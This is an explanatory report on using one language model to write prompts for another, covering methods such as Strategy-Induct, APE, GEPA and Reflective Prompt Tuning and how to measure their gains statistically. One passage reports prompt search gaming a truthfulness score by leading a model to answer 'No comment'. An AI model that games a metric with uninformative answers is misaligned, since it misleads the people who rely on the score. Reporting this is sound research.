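# Using one language model to write prompts for another, and how prompt quality relates to model scale

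## What it means for one model to write prompts for another

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to other text, called a prompt. Most prompts contain an instruction, which stays the same from one use to the next, and a part that changes, such as the question to answer. The wording of the instruction affects how often the model answers correctly, and people have put a good deal of effort into writing and revising instructions by hand. A language model can also do this work. Someone shows it a few examples of a task and asks for an instruction, which a second model, often a cheaper one, then follows on new questions.

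It is hard to tell which models write good prompts for other models. A large model may understand a task better than a small one and so explain it better, but it may also write long, complicated instructions that a small model cannot follow.

### An example

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that were once difficult for language models, includes a task called "snarks". Each question shows two nearly identical sentences, and the correct answer is the sarcastic one. In one pair, the first sentence expresses pity for a man who will have to do without his job, and the second expresses pity for a man who will have to do without his yacht.

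In *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) gave three such pairs, without the answers, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025. The model drafted a plan for each pair and then merged the plans into a single instruction. The instruction is to look for signs of sarcasm, such as irony and exaggeration, in each sentence and then choose between the two. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 76% of the snarks questions right. With only a short label for the task, it had scored 50%, the score expected from guessing.

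In that case the model wrote for itself. The researchers also tested models on instructions written by other models, and one pairing resembles how a business might use the method. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, wrote an instruction for each of 23 tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, followed them. Llama's accuracy rose by 7.88 percentage points, from 62.0% to about 69.9%, while instructions it had written itself added only 3.3 points. GPT-4o scored 84.1% on the same tasks with the plain labels, so its instructions closed just over a third of the gap between the two models. The researchers sampled 25 questions per task, so one question moves the score on a single task by four points, though the averages over 23 tasks are steadier.

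### Writer, tuning model and recipient

The writer is the model that composes a prompt, and the recipient is the model that answers questions with it. The prompt is the recipient's own if the two are the same model, and borrowed if they are different. A prompt's gain is the recipient's accuracy with that prompt minus its accuracy with a plain baseline prompt, in percentage points.

Many procedures involve a third model, called the tuning model. A prompt optimiser is a procedure that proposes prompts, tests them on the tuning model with sample questions and revises them. The tuning model is often the intended recipient, but a developer may tune on a small model to save money and then use the finished prompt on a large one.

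Published studies vary different roles, which makes their results easy to misread. Chen and colleagues used no tuning model, since each writer produced its instruction without trial runs. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, kept one writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and tuned prompts for chess puzzles on eight other models. (Two of their six optimisers use no writer, because they only select worked examples to add to the prompt.) *Spurious Prompts* (2026), which studies text that is unrelated to the task but still changes a model's answers, is one of the few studies to vary the size of the writer. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) searched for prompts on a very small model, then ran them unchanged on much larger ones. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use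 in Black-box LLMs*, reversed the usual order of size and trained a small writer, the "prompter", to instruct a larger "worker".

| Study | Writer | Tuning model | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Varies | None | Varies |
| Lesort and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Varies over eight models | The tuning model, then the others |
| *Spurious Prompts* | Qwen3.5 with 27, 9 or 4 billion parameters | Varies | The tuning model, then others |
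| *One Model, Many Modes* | A separate proposer model | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B |
| Sayana and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, after training | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

When Lesort and colleagues moved prompts between models in the chess study, they labelled each prompt with the model it had been tuned on. GPT-4o mini therefore appears as the source of a prompt that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote. A reader who thought the label named the writer would credit a model that solves about 6% of the puzzles with the work of one that solves about 55%.

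### Kinds of prompt and kinds of model

A task-level prompt is one instruction reused for every question of a task, like the sarcasm instruction above. A per-question prompt is written for a single question. The difference matters a great deal when the writer is stronger than the recipient, because a writer that sees the question can work out the answer and put all or most of it into the instruction. The recipient's score then reflects the writer's ability to solve the problem. Per-question prompts also take more compute, since the writer has to run for every question. Planning afresh for each question doesn't always help, either. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to devise a new strategy for every snarks question before answering, it scored 40%, well below its result with the reusable instruction.

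Some cases fall in between. Sayana and colleagues trained their prompt-writing model in two ways, once to produce a single fixed prompt and once to produce a prompt for each task from its description. This report counts both kinds of prompt as task-level because neither depends on the particular question.

A model's size is usually measured by its parameter count, the number of trained weights it has. Meta's Llama 3.1 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but companies such as OpenAI and Google rarely publish the count for their models. The count can also be misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one word. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per word.

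Task accuracy is the share of a task's questions that a model answers correctly, so it depends on both the model and the task. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4o mini on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, 85.0% to 79.5%, but lost at decoding words written in a simple letter-shift cipher, 44.2% to 77.4%. Accuracy also depends on the prompt used to measure it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 78.3% on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks with plain labels and 85.5% with its own instructions. Anyone claiming that accurate models write better prompts therefore has to specify the task and prompt used to measure accuracy.

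A standard model answers directly or after brief working, while a reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length first. Many recent models can do either, and the user chooses how much reasoning to allow. This choice can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 78.3% on a set of 24 difficult tasks at its low reasoning setting and 85.0% at its high one, with the same weights. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reviewed thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

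### Why it matters who writes the prompt

One reason to do this is to save money. With a task-level prompt, the expensive model runs only while the prompt is being prepared, and the cheap model handles every call afterwards. In the chess study, 1,000 calls cost $9.16 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $0.17 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. However, Flash Lite solved 26% of the puzzles, compared with 55% for Flash, and the best prompt that Lesort and colleagues found for Flash Lite closed about a quarter of that gap.

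Sometimes a prompt makes up the whole gap between a smaller model and a larger one. Sayana and colleagues report that on one task, Gemini Flash with a written prompt reached 91%, while the larger and more expensive Gemini Pro reached 72.5% without one. Using the smaller model saves a little less than the difference in list prices, because a long instruction adds to the cost of every call. In the chess study, optimised prompts raised the running cost of all but one of the models.

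The other reason concerns testing AI systems. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques for this, including careful prompting, giving the model tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. A test that skips these steps may understate what a model can do, and what a skilled or malicious user could do with it. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. That range covers elicitation techniques in general, and prompting alone may well produce a smaller improvement.

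On the sarcasm task, seven of the 18 models that Chen and colleagues tested scored 40% or less when they had only the label "Snarks (Sarcasm Detection)". Mistral Small 2 scored 24%, or about six questions in 25, and random guessing would score that low less than 1% of the time. Most likely, these models could often tell the sentences apart but chose the wrong one, because the label doesn't specify which to pick. Mistral Small 2 scored 88% with an instruction it had written from three unanswered sample questions, using a simpler method without the separate plans. An evaluator who had tested it with only the label would have concluded that it could not recognise sarcasm.

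No one knows how often this happens in published research. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their review state conclusions about "AI" in general when the paper tested particular models. These were often older or cheaper models, tested under settings that the paper only partly describes. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations, and they say they do not know which results would change with a better model or prompt.

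### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Claims about model-written prompts tend to run together several questions, and each of them calls for a different comparison.

The simplest question is whether a model-written prompt helps at all. Answering it requires comparing the written prompt with the baseline on the same recipient. Chen and colleagues made this comparison 60 times, with 20 model configurations on three sets of tasks, each model using a prompt it had written itself. Accuracy rose in 50 cases, stayed level in three and fell in seven. A written prompt is therefore likely to help under those conditions, though the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and most are far weaker than current ones.

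Whether a stronger writer helps more is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing at least two writers for the same recipient. In one such comparison, Llama 3.1 8B gained more from GPT-4o's prompts than from its own. In another, reported in *Spurious Prompts*, larger writers found more effective prompts on average, although not for every combination of model and test. That result is only indirect evidence about ordinary instructions, because searching for irrelevant text that happens to shift a model's answers is a different skill from explaining a task.

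A "stronger" model can mean a larger one or a more accurate one. Size and accuracy usually rise together, and a study in which the largest writer is also the most accurate cannot show which of the two matters. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt quality "correlates more with task performance than with model size alone", mainly because two Gemini models of different sizes had similar accuracy and wrote prompts of similar quality. Training can also matter apart from size and accuracy. Sayana and colleagues trained a small writer that raised a larger model's accuracy on a logic task from 52.5% to 90.1%. But the writer had practised on that same task, with feedback on its earlier attempts, so the result is little guide to how well a model of the same size would write prompts without this training.

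Finally, a prompt that helps one model may do nothing for another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models, each with prompts optimised for the others, on a benchmark of whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, so the benefits mostly did not carry over. In *One Model, Many Modes*, prompts tuned on Qwen3-1.7B improved two much larger models on all six measures of diversity and novelty in creative writing. However, a prompt that makes a model's writing more varied may not make its answers more accurate.

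The answers to these questions can differ even within a single study. In *Spurious Prompts*, larger writer models did better on average, but prompts found for one recipient model generally transferred poorly to others.

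## How a model is made to write a prompt

The simplest way to get a prompt from a language model is to show it a few solved examples of a task and ask what the instruction must have been. Researchers call this instruction induction. In more elaborate procedures, the model plans before it writes, or each draft is tested on the model that will use the prompt and the results are returned to the writer. These steps require more model calls and different skills from the writer.

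### Inferring an instruction from solved examples

In *Instruction Induction* (2022), Honovich, Shaham and colleagues gave a model five inputs with their correct outputs. They told the model that a friend had produced the outputs by following an instruction, and had it supply that instruction. If the inputs included "cat" and "box" and the outputs "cats" and "boxes", a good answer would be "write the plural". They scored each instruction by giving it to a model with new inputs and counting the correct outputs, a measure they called execution accuracy. Because this measure depends only on the outputs, an instruction could still score well if its wording was completely different from a person's.

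Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, added a selection step in a procedure called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). The writer model produces 50 candidate instructions by default. APE tests them all on the recipient model using a few questions with known answers, drops the low scorers, tests the rest on more questions and keeps the best. With InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, the selected instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 simple language tasks. Trimmed average accuracy across the tasks was 81.0% with APE's instructions and 74.9% with the human ones. Selection also partly makes up for a weak writer, because even small models produced a few good instructions in a large enough batch.

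This kind of search finds the instructions that score best, whether or not they produce useful answers. Zhou and colleagues also looked for instructions that would make InstructGPT more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of the instructions they found scored very high on truthfulness by leading the model to answers such as "No comment", which are never false but are uninformative.

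More recently, Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-MII*, used reinforcement learning to train a model specifically for instruction induction.

### Strategy-Induct

Instruction induction needs someone to supply correct answers, but Strategy-Induct, the method behind the sarcasm instruction for snarks, needs only questions. It replaces the answers with plans drafted by the model writing the prompt.

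Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be three sample questions from one task, and let d be a short label for the task. The writer first drafts a strategy sᵢ for each question:

sᵢ = LLM(P₁, d, xᵢ)

Here P₁ is a fixed template that asks for a numbered plan and forbids the writer to solve the question. The writer then receives the three questions with their strategies and merges them into one instruction, I:

I = LLM(P₂, d, {(s₁, x₁), (s₂, x₂), (s₃, x₃)})

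The template P₂ asks for a statement of the task, a description of the input and a list of steps. Finally, the recipient uses the instruction to answer each new question x:

y = LLM(I, x)

The writer runs four times per task, and only the finished instruction passes to the recipient.

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a plan for each of the three sample questions from snarks. For the pair about the job and the yacht, the plan was to consider how serious each loss would be. The second pair expressed pity for a man who, after years of work, got a scholarship of only $50,000 or only $50, and the plan was to compare the reward with the years of work. The third pair was advice to try not to be poor, or not to be rude, because it is much easier, and the plan was to consider how hard it is to escape poverty and how easy it is to be polite. None of the plans gives an answer, although the first comes close by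 noting that concern over a lost luxury may be sarcastic.

The merged instruction leaves out the jobs, yachts and scholarships and keeps only general advice on spotting sarcasm.

Chen and colleagues also show how such an instruction changed an answer from GPT-4o. The task was to identify which of two pieces of advice for defeating a stronger army was sarcastic, to fight on its terms or to fight on your own terms. With only the task label, GPT-4o looked for the better military strategy and wrongly chose the sensible advice. It correctly chose the absurd advice when given a Strategy-Induct instruction.

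Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 40% to 76%, but the 40% is what it scored when it made a new plan for each question. It scored 50% with only the label, so the gain over that score is 26 points. It also scored 76% with an instruction written from the same kind of sample questions without any plans, so the planning step did not improve this model's score on this task.

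### What a model gains from its own instructions

Chen and colleagues tested Strategy-Induct on three datasets. BBH-Induct has 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and Evals-Induct has 24 tasks from a collection of tests published by OpenAI, such as finding checkmate in one move and calculating electrical resistance. Shift Cipher consists of seven-letter words in which every letter has moved the same number of places along the alphabet, from 1 to 25. With a shift of three, for example, "fkrrvhg" decodes to "choosed". (Some of the words are not standard English.)

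Chen and colleagues compared the method with three baselines. Plain step-by-step prompting gives the recipient the task label and asks it to reason before answering. Strategic Chain-of-Thought also asks it to devise a strategy for each question. INDUCT has the writer produce an instruction directly from the label and the three questions. INDUCT comes from *Induct-Learn* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, in which the writer also received the correct answers. Here they withheld the answers to make the comparison equal, so their results do not show whether plans are as useful as answers.

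Each of the 20 model configurations followed instructions it had written itself. The table shows Strategy-Induct's record against plain step-by-step prompting and the average gain from each way of writing the instruction.

| Dataset | Wins, ties and losses | Average gain, Strategy-Induct | Average gain, INDUCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-Induct | 19, 0, 1 | 3.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Evals-Induct | 15, 0, 5 | 1.1 points | −0.5 points |
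| Shift Cipher | 16, 3, 1 | 8.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Total | 50, 3, 7 | | |

The planning step therefore adds about two points on average. Strategy-Induct beat INDUCT in 44 of 60 comparisons, tied in three and lost in 13. It beat Strategic Chain-of-Thought in 52 and lost in eight, but some of those wins are weak evidence for the method. On the cipher, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting scored 98.4% with plain prompting and 24.6% with Strategic Chain-of-Thought, largely because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

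The plain baseline on BBH-Induct is also unusually weak. To build the dataset, the researchers replaced the task description in each question with a short label. A film recommendation question, for instance, became four film titles and four options under the label "Similar Movie Recommendation". Some of the gain on this dataset probably comes from restoring information an ordinary user would have included. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions that need no such explanation, Strategy-Induct gained an average of only 0.7 points across 17 configurations.

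On the cipher, the largest models gained most on uncommon shifts. Models already do well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common in text online. Chen and colleagues suggest that the instructions help with the other shifts by explaining how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. But a model's own instruction can also make it perform worse. GPT-4o mini's score on the cipher fell from 77.4% to 66.6%, and on an object-counting task, some of the smaller models tended to classify the objects instead of counting them.

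More sample questions do not always help. On BBH-Induct, accuracy averaged 78.8% with plain prompting, 80.6% with one question, 82.1% with three and 81.7% with five, so the first question brought over half of the gain. Three questions beat one for 19 of the 20 configurations, but five beat three for only seven, tied for one and did worse for 12. Chen and colleagues suggest that five questions with their plans may be too much for some prompt-writing models to condense. The results do not fit that explanation very well, because Mistral Nemo 12B, one of the weakest models, improved by 3.4 points with five questions, while o3-mini did slightly worse.

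### Procedures that test and revise

A writer using Strategy-Induct gets no feedback on whether its instruction works. Prompt optimisers provide that feedback, but they need a way to score answers, usually a set of questions with known answers. They also need a tuning model, which in the studies below is the recipient.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, an optimiser for programs that call a language model several times, for example to search for documents and then answer from them. The writer model proposes instructions for each call, based on information about the program and its data. MIPRO combines these instructions with worked examples, tests some of the combinations on small batches of questions, and fits a statistical model to predict how well other combinations would score.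 Because this search chooses among the instructions, the writer model only has to supply plausible options. With Llama 3 8B, MIPRO beat simpler optimisers on five of seven programs.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, gave the writer much more information about what went wrong. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and builds up a pool of revised versions. Each round has three steps:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of questions.
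2. The writer receives the prompt, the recipient's reasoning and answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages from a program that failed to run. It then revises the prompt.
3. The recipient answers the same batch with the new prompt. If the score improves, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

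To choose which prompt to revise, GEPA finds the top-scoring prompts for each validation question. It discards any prompt that another one matches or beats on every question and beats on at least one. It then picks at random among the rest, with probability proportional to the number of questions each one leads on. If one prompt leads on six questions and another on one, GEPA chooses the second about one time in seven. Always revising the prompt with the best average could get the search stuck, because a prompt with a lower average may handle questions that the leader gets wrong.

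GEPA's prompts can be long and specific. In one program, the original prompt asked GPT-4.1 mini to write a search query from a question and a summary of the documents already found. GEPA's version warns against paraphrasing the question and explains how to look for missing facts. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. Across their benchmarks, Agrawal and colleagues report an overall gain of 13% for GEPA and 5.6% for MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO.

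It is unclear how much of GEPA's success depends on the writer learning from mistakes. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, varied the information given to the writer in a similar loop, with Qwen3.5-9B as both writer and recipient. When the writer received only failed attempts, accuracy rose by an average of 8.0 points over five datasets, mostly because it doubled on one set of mathematics problems. When the writer received a random mix of attempts, accuracy rose by 3.6 points. When it received only the current prompt and a description of the task, accuracy rose by 4.5 points if the loop tested drafts on a few questions before accepting one, and by 1.4 points if it did not. Each variant ran only once per dataset, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a loop can evidently improve accuracy somewhat even if the writer never receives a failed attempt.

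Working from small batches may also have a drawback. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that GEPA's writer tends to add a rule for each new error, which makes prompts longer but no more accurate. In ESPO's own optimiser, the writer sorts all the errors on the training questions into three to seven patterns before revising the prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as writer and recipient, ESPO averaged 74.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.9% for GEPA and 44.0% for MIPROv2, and its prompts were about half as long as GEPA's. Forcing GEPA to write shorter prompts left its average almost unchanged. However, every optimiser started from deliberately bad prompts, one of which instructed the model to refuse to answer. The results therefore show how well each method recovers from a bad start, and MIPROv2 might compare better if given sensible starting prompts.

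*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, which leaves the main prompt fixed and adds a "playbook" of reusable strategies to it. A model attempts a question with the current playbook, a reflection step draws lessons from the attempt, and a curation step updates the playbook. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has a model revise the workflow itself. This method reached higher training accuracy than ACE, which used 4.8 times as many trial runs.

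### Reflective Prompt Tuning step by step

In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) modelled their procedure on how a person revises a prompt. They tried four models as writers of prompts for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and GPT-5 was the most successful.

Each round begins by running the current prompt on the whole training set. For every question, the recipient gives its reasoning, its answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. For each wrong answer, a critic model then receives the question, the correct answer and the recipient's full response, and writes up to three diagnoses. Each diagnosis has a short label that could apply to other questions, such as "wrong bridge entity", and an explanation of what went wrong in this case.

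Another model groups similar diagnoses into 10 or 20 topics, depending on the dataset. Only topics that cover more than a tenth of the diagnoses go into a report, together with examples and the overall scores. The writer then produces the next prompt:

pₜ₊₁ = LLM(pₜ, Rₜ, Mₜ)

Here pₜ is the current prompt, Rₜ is the new report and Mₜ is a memory of all earlier reports. The memory lets the writer check whether a failure has persisted through several revisions and avoid repeating an edit that did not work. The loop stops when the writer judges that accuracy has levelled off or the budget runs out. The researchers then choose the prompt that did best on a separate development set. This is often not the last one, because prompts kept growing after their accuracy had stopped improving.

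On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several passages, the first prompt told the recipient to reason from the passages and check that they supported its answer. GPT-5's final version runs to more than a page and tells the recipient to follow every link in a chain of facts and return the last item, not one from the middle. Many of its other rules concern the form of the answer, such as replying "100" when a passage says "approximately 100". HotpotQA marks answers by their exact form, so part of the improvement probably comes from matching the marking scheme. On the mathematics problems, the failures that survived the most revisions included arithmetic and algebra errors, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest that prompting alone may not fix such failures.

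They also ran ACE, GEPA and MIPRO with the same recipient. The table shows the scores before and after optimisation, with GPT-5 as the writer. Formula is a set of financial calculations.

| Optimiser | HotpotQA | LiveBench-Math | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 55.4 → 66.6 | 54.1 → 61.6 | 71.1 → 85.5 |
| GEPA | 46.6 → 64.4 | 40.6 → 46.2 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| MIPRO | 48.8 → 66.8 | 40.7 → 47.6 | 73.5 → 76.5 |
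| Reflective Prompt Tuning | 55.5 → 68.4 | 58.1 → 70.5 | 72.3 → 84.0 |

Reflective Prompt Tuning has the highest final score on two of the three tasks, but the comparison does not establish which procedure is best, because the optimisers started from different prompts. On LiveBench-Math, its starting prompt scored higher than the final prompts from GEPA and MIPRO. On HotpotQA, GEPA and MIPRO improved by about 18 points, compared with 12.9 for Reflective Prompt Tuning.

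### What each procedure needs

Strategy-Induct is the only one of these procedures that works as designed for someone with a handful of questions and no answers. The optimisers need far more data and many more calls. Zhou and Cheng's loop, for example, makes up to about 3,950 calls, nearly all to the recipient, over 20 rounds with 150 validation questions.

The procedures also differ in how much they depend on the writer model's ability. APE and MIPRO can tolerate many poor proposals because they test the proposals and discard the weak ones. Reflective Prompt Tuning depends more on the quality of each revision, and its average final score fell from 74.3 to 68.5 when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-5 as the writer.

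| Procedure | Labelled answers | Access to the recipient | Calls needed to produce a prompt | Skill asked of the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction induction | About five | None | One | Spotting the rule that links inputs to outputs |
| APE | Yes, also for scoring | Scores | 50 proposals by default, plus tests of each | Producing at least one good instruction among many |
| Strategy-Induct | None | None | Four | Planning a solution without the answer, then generalising from several plans |
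| MIPRO | Yes, or another way to score | Scores | One for each test question in every trial, or more for programs with several steps | Proposing varied instructions that suit the program and data |
| GEPA | Yes, or another way to score | Reasoning, answers and scores | Up to about 3,950 in Zhou and Cheng's version | Finding the cause of a few failures and correcting the prompt |
| ACE | Usually, as feedback on attempts | Attempts and their results | Roughly three per training question in each pass | Drawing reusable lessons from single attempts |
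| Reflective Prompt Tuning | Yes, several hundred in most tests | Reasoning, answers and stated confidence | Roughly 700 per round on HotpotQA | Relating recurring failures to faults in the prompt, and learning from earlier revisions |

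## How to measure whether a written prompt helps

The gain from a written prompt is often hard to interpret. A difference of two or three points may be due to chance, and a large one may come from something other than a good explanation of the task, such as a rule about answer format.

### Choosing the baseline

A weak baseline makes almost any written prompt look good. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Given only the problem, the model answered 84.3% correctly. When a few handwritten sentences also asked it to work step by step and put its answer in a particular format, it answered 95.7% correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote and revised a longer prompt that scored 95.2%, about 11 points better than no instructions but no better than the handwritten ones.

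A fair baseline states the task, the permitted answers and the format, as an ordinary user would. For classification tasks, Xiao and colleagues used a baseline that tells the model to classify the input, lists the possible labels and forbids any other text. Their second baseline adds worked examples after the same instruction. Comparing a written instruction with this second baseline shows whether the written instruction helps the recipient model more than adding examples to the basic one.

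Chen and colleagues' short-label baseline contains the same layout rules as their written prompts. Both ask for step-by-step reasoning and then a final answer between fixed markers. In the sarcasm example they print, the two versions differ in the closing line as well as the instruction. Both closing lines ask the model to think step by step, but the one in the written prompt also refers it to the numbered steps in the instruction. A stricter comparison would change only the instruction.

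### Gains and the transfer matrix

Let A(r, p) be the percentage of questions that recipient r answers correctly with prompt p. This is the same quantity as execution accuracy in *Instruction Induction*. The gain that writer w brings to recipient r is

G(w, r) = A(r, prompt of w) − A(r, baseline)

A transfer matrix holds these gains for every combination of writer and recipient. To score a writer, a researcher averages its gains over all the recipients except the writer itself:

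S(w) = average of G(w, r) over all r other than w

The score excludes the writer model's own result because it is meant to measure how useful the writer's prompts are to other models, and a model may follow its own wording unusually easily.

The table shows a small part of the matrix for the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, using figures from Chen and colleagues. The last column is explained below.

| Recipient | Baseline accuracy | Gain, own prompt | Gain, GPT-4o's prompt | Share of errors removed by GPT-4o's prompt |
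|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.03% | 3.30 | 7.88 | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.09% | 6.90 | 5.33 | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.04% | 3.48 | 3.95 | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.12% | 3.53 | 3.53 | 22.2% |

GPT-4o's score as a writer for the three Llama models is the average of 7.88, 5.33 and 3.95, or 5.7 points.

Leaving out each writer's own result gives each writer a slightly different set of recipients. This tends to favour strong writers because recipients with low baselines have more room to improve, so a weak writer loses an easy recipient from its average while a strong writer loses a hard one. Someone comparing two writers can avoid this by averaging only over recipients other than those two.

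Room to improve also matters when comparing recipients. A gain of four points is modest for a model that starts at 60% and large for one that starts at 95%. A second measure allows for this by dividing the gain by the baseline error rate:

share of errors removed = G(w, r) / (100 − A(r, baseline))

The two measures, points gained and share of errors removed, can lead to opposite conclusions. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's prompts raised the smallest Llama model's score by the most points, and they conclude that smaller models benefit more from detailed prompts. But the smallest model also started with the most errors, and the prompts removed a smaller share of its errors than of the two larger models' errors.

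The second measure, the share of errors removed, becomes unreliable when the baseline is close to 100%. With the baseline prompt, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting scored 98.4% on the cipher task, making ten mistakes in 625 questions. A single question therefore changes the measure by ten percentage points. It is best to report both measures, along with the baseline.

### Are GPT-4o's gains larger than chance?

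GPT-4o did better with some prompts written by other models than with its own. Its own prompts added 3.53 percentage points to its baseline of 84.12%, while prompts from Mistral Large 2 added 4.63 and prompts from Gemini 2.0 Pro Exp, an experimental Google model, added 5.62. These gains removed 22%, 29% and 35% of its baseline errors, respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that another model's prompt may introduce a different way of reasoning, but the differences should be tested against chance before accepting an explanation.

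Only the questions on which two prompts lead to different results matter for this. Let f be the fraction of questions that the new prompt fixes, meaning that the recipient was wrong before and is right now, and let b be the fraction that it breaks. With n questions,

G = f − b

standard error of G = √((f + b − G²) / n)

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to the choice of questions. A difference of at least two standard errors is unlikely to be luck. (Here G is a fraction, so 0.01 is one percentage point.)

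Chen and colleagues tested 25 questions from each of 23 tasks, which makes 575. They do not report how many answers changed from one prompt to another, so suppose that any two prompts disagree on 10% of questions. The standard error is then √(0.10 / 575), or about 1.3 points. (Two of the tasks come in three versions, and the published averages suggest that the researchers took 25 questions from each version, or 675 in all. The standard error hardly changes.)

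| Comparison for GPT-4o | Difference in points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Own prompts and baseline | 3.53 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2's prompts and own | 1.10 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Exp's prompts and Mistral Large 2's | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Exp's prompts and own | 2.09 | 1.6 |

Chance alone would rarely produce a gain as large as the one from GPT-4o's own prompts. Under the 10% assumption, about 58 answers changed, roughly 39 for the better and 19 for the worse. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The evidence for differences between prompt writers is much weaker. Even the largest gap, between Gemini's prompts and GPT-4o's own, corresponds to a split of about 35 to 23, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

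These conclusions depend on the assumed rate of disagreement. At 5%, the largest gap between writers would be just over two standard errors. At 20%, even the gain from GPT-4o's own prompts would be slightly below two standard errors. Researchers could settle this by publishing the result for each question, or at least how many answers each prompt fixed and broke.

Picking the best of several writers exaggerates chance differences. If ten writers were equally good and any two of their prompts produced different scores on 10% of the 575 questions, the top writer would still appear about 1.4 points better than the average.

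### How many questions a study needs

The same reasoning gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm,

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

where d is the fraction of questions on which the two prompts disagree. With d at 0.10 and a gap of one point, n is about 7,800. BBH-Induct has only 5,161 questions, so even the full dataset would be too small. A gap of two points needs about 2,000 questions, and 575 questions are enough to detect a gap of about 3.7 points.

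These numbers apply only if both prompts are tested on the same questions and the results are compared question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and pairing cancels much of that shared variation. In the GPT-4o example, treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would raise the standard error from 1.3 to about 2.1 points, and the gain from GPT-4o's own prompts would no longer be clearly distinguishable from noise. Pairing can help even more when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), it can allow researchers to detect differences several times smaller. The calculations are standard, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies them directly to the output of common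 testing programs.

Running each question several times also reduces noise, but only the noise from variation in the model's answers. Miller gives an example where questions range evenly from ones a model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

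Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always chooses its most likely next word and gives nearly the same answer on every run. They report no repeated runs, and almost all the single-task scores they list are multiples of four points, as one run of 25 questions would produce. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Doing so can turn a model's 60% chance of answering a question correctly into 100%, and a 40% chance into 0%. The runs then agree, but the scores vary more from one question to the next. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature triples the smallest variance that repeated sampling could achieve.

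### Prompts are a sample too

If a writer produces one prompt for each of 23 tasks, the evaluation covers only 23 of the prompts it could have written. With different sample questions, or on another attempt, the writer might have produced better or worse ones. Testing each prompt on more questions does not reduce the variation that comes from the choice of prompt, a point that *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes about evaluation in general.

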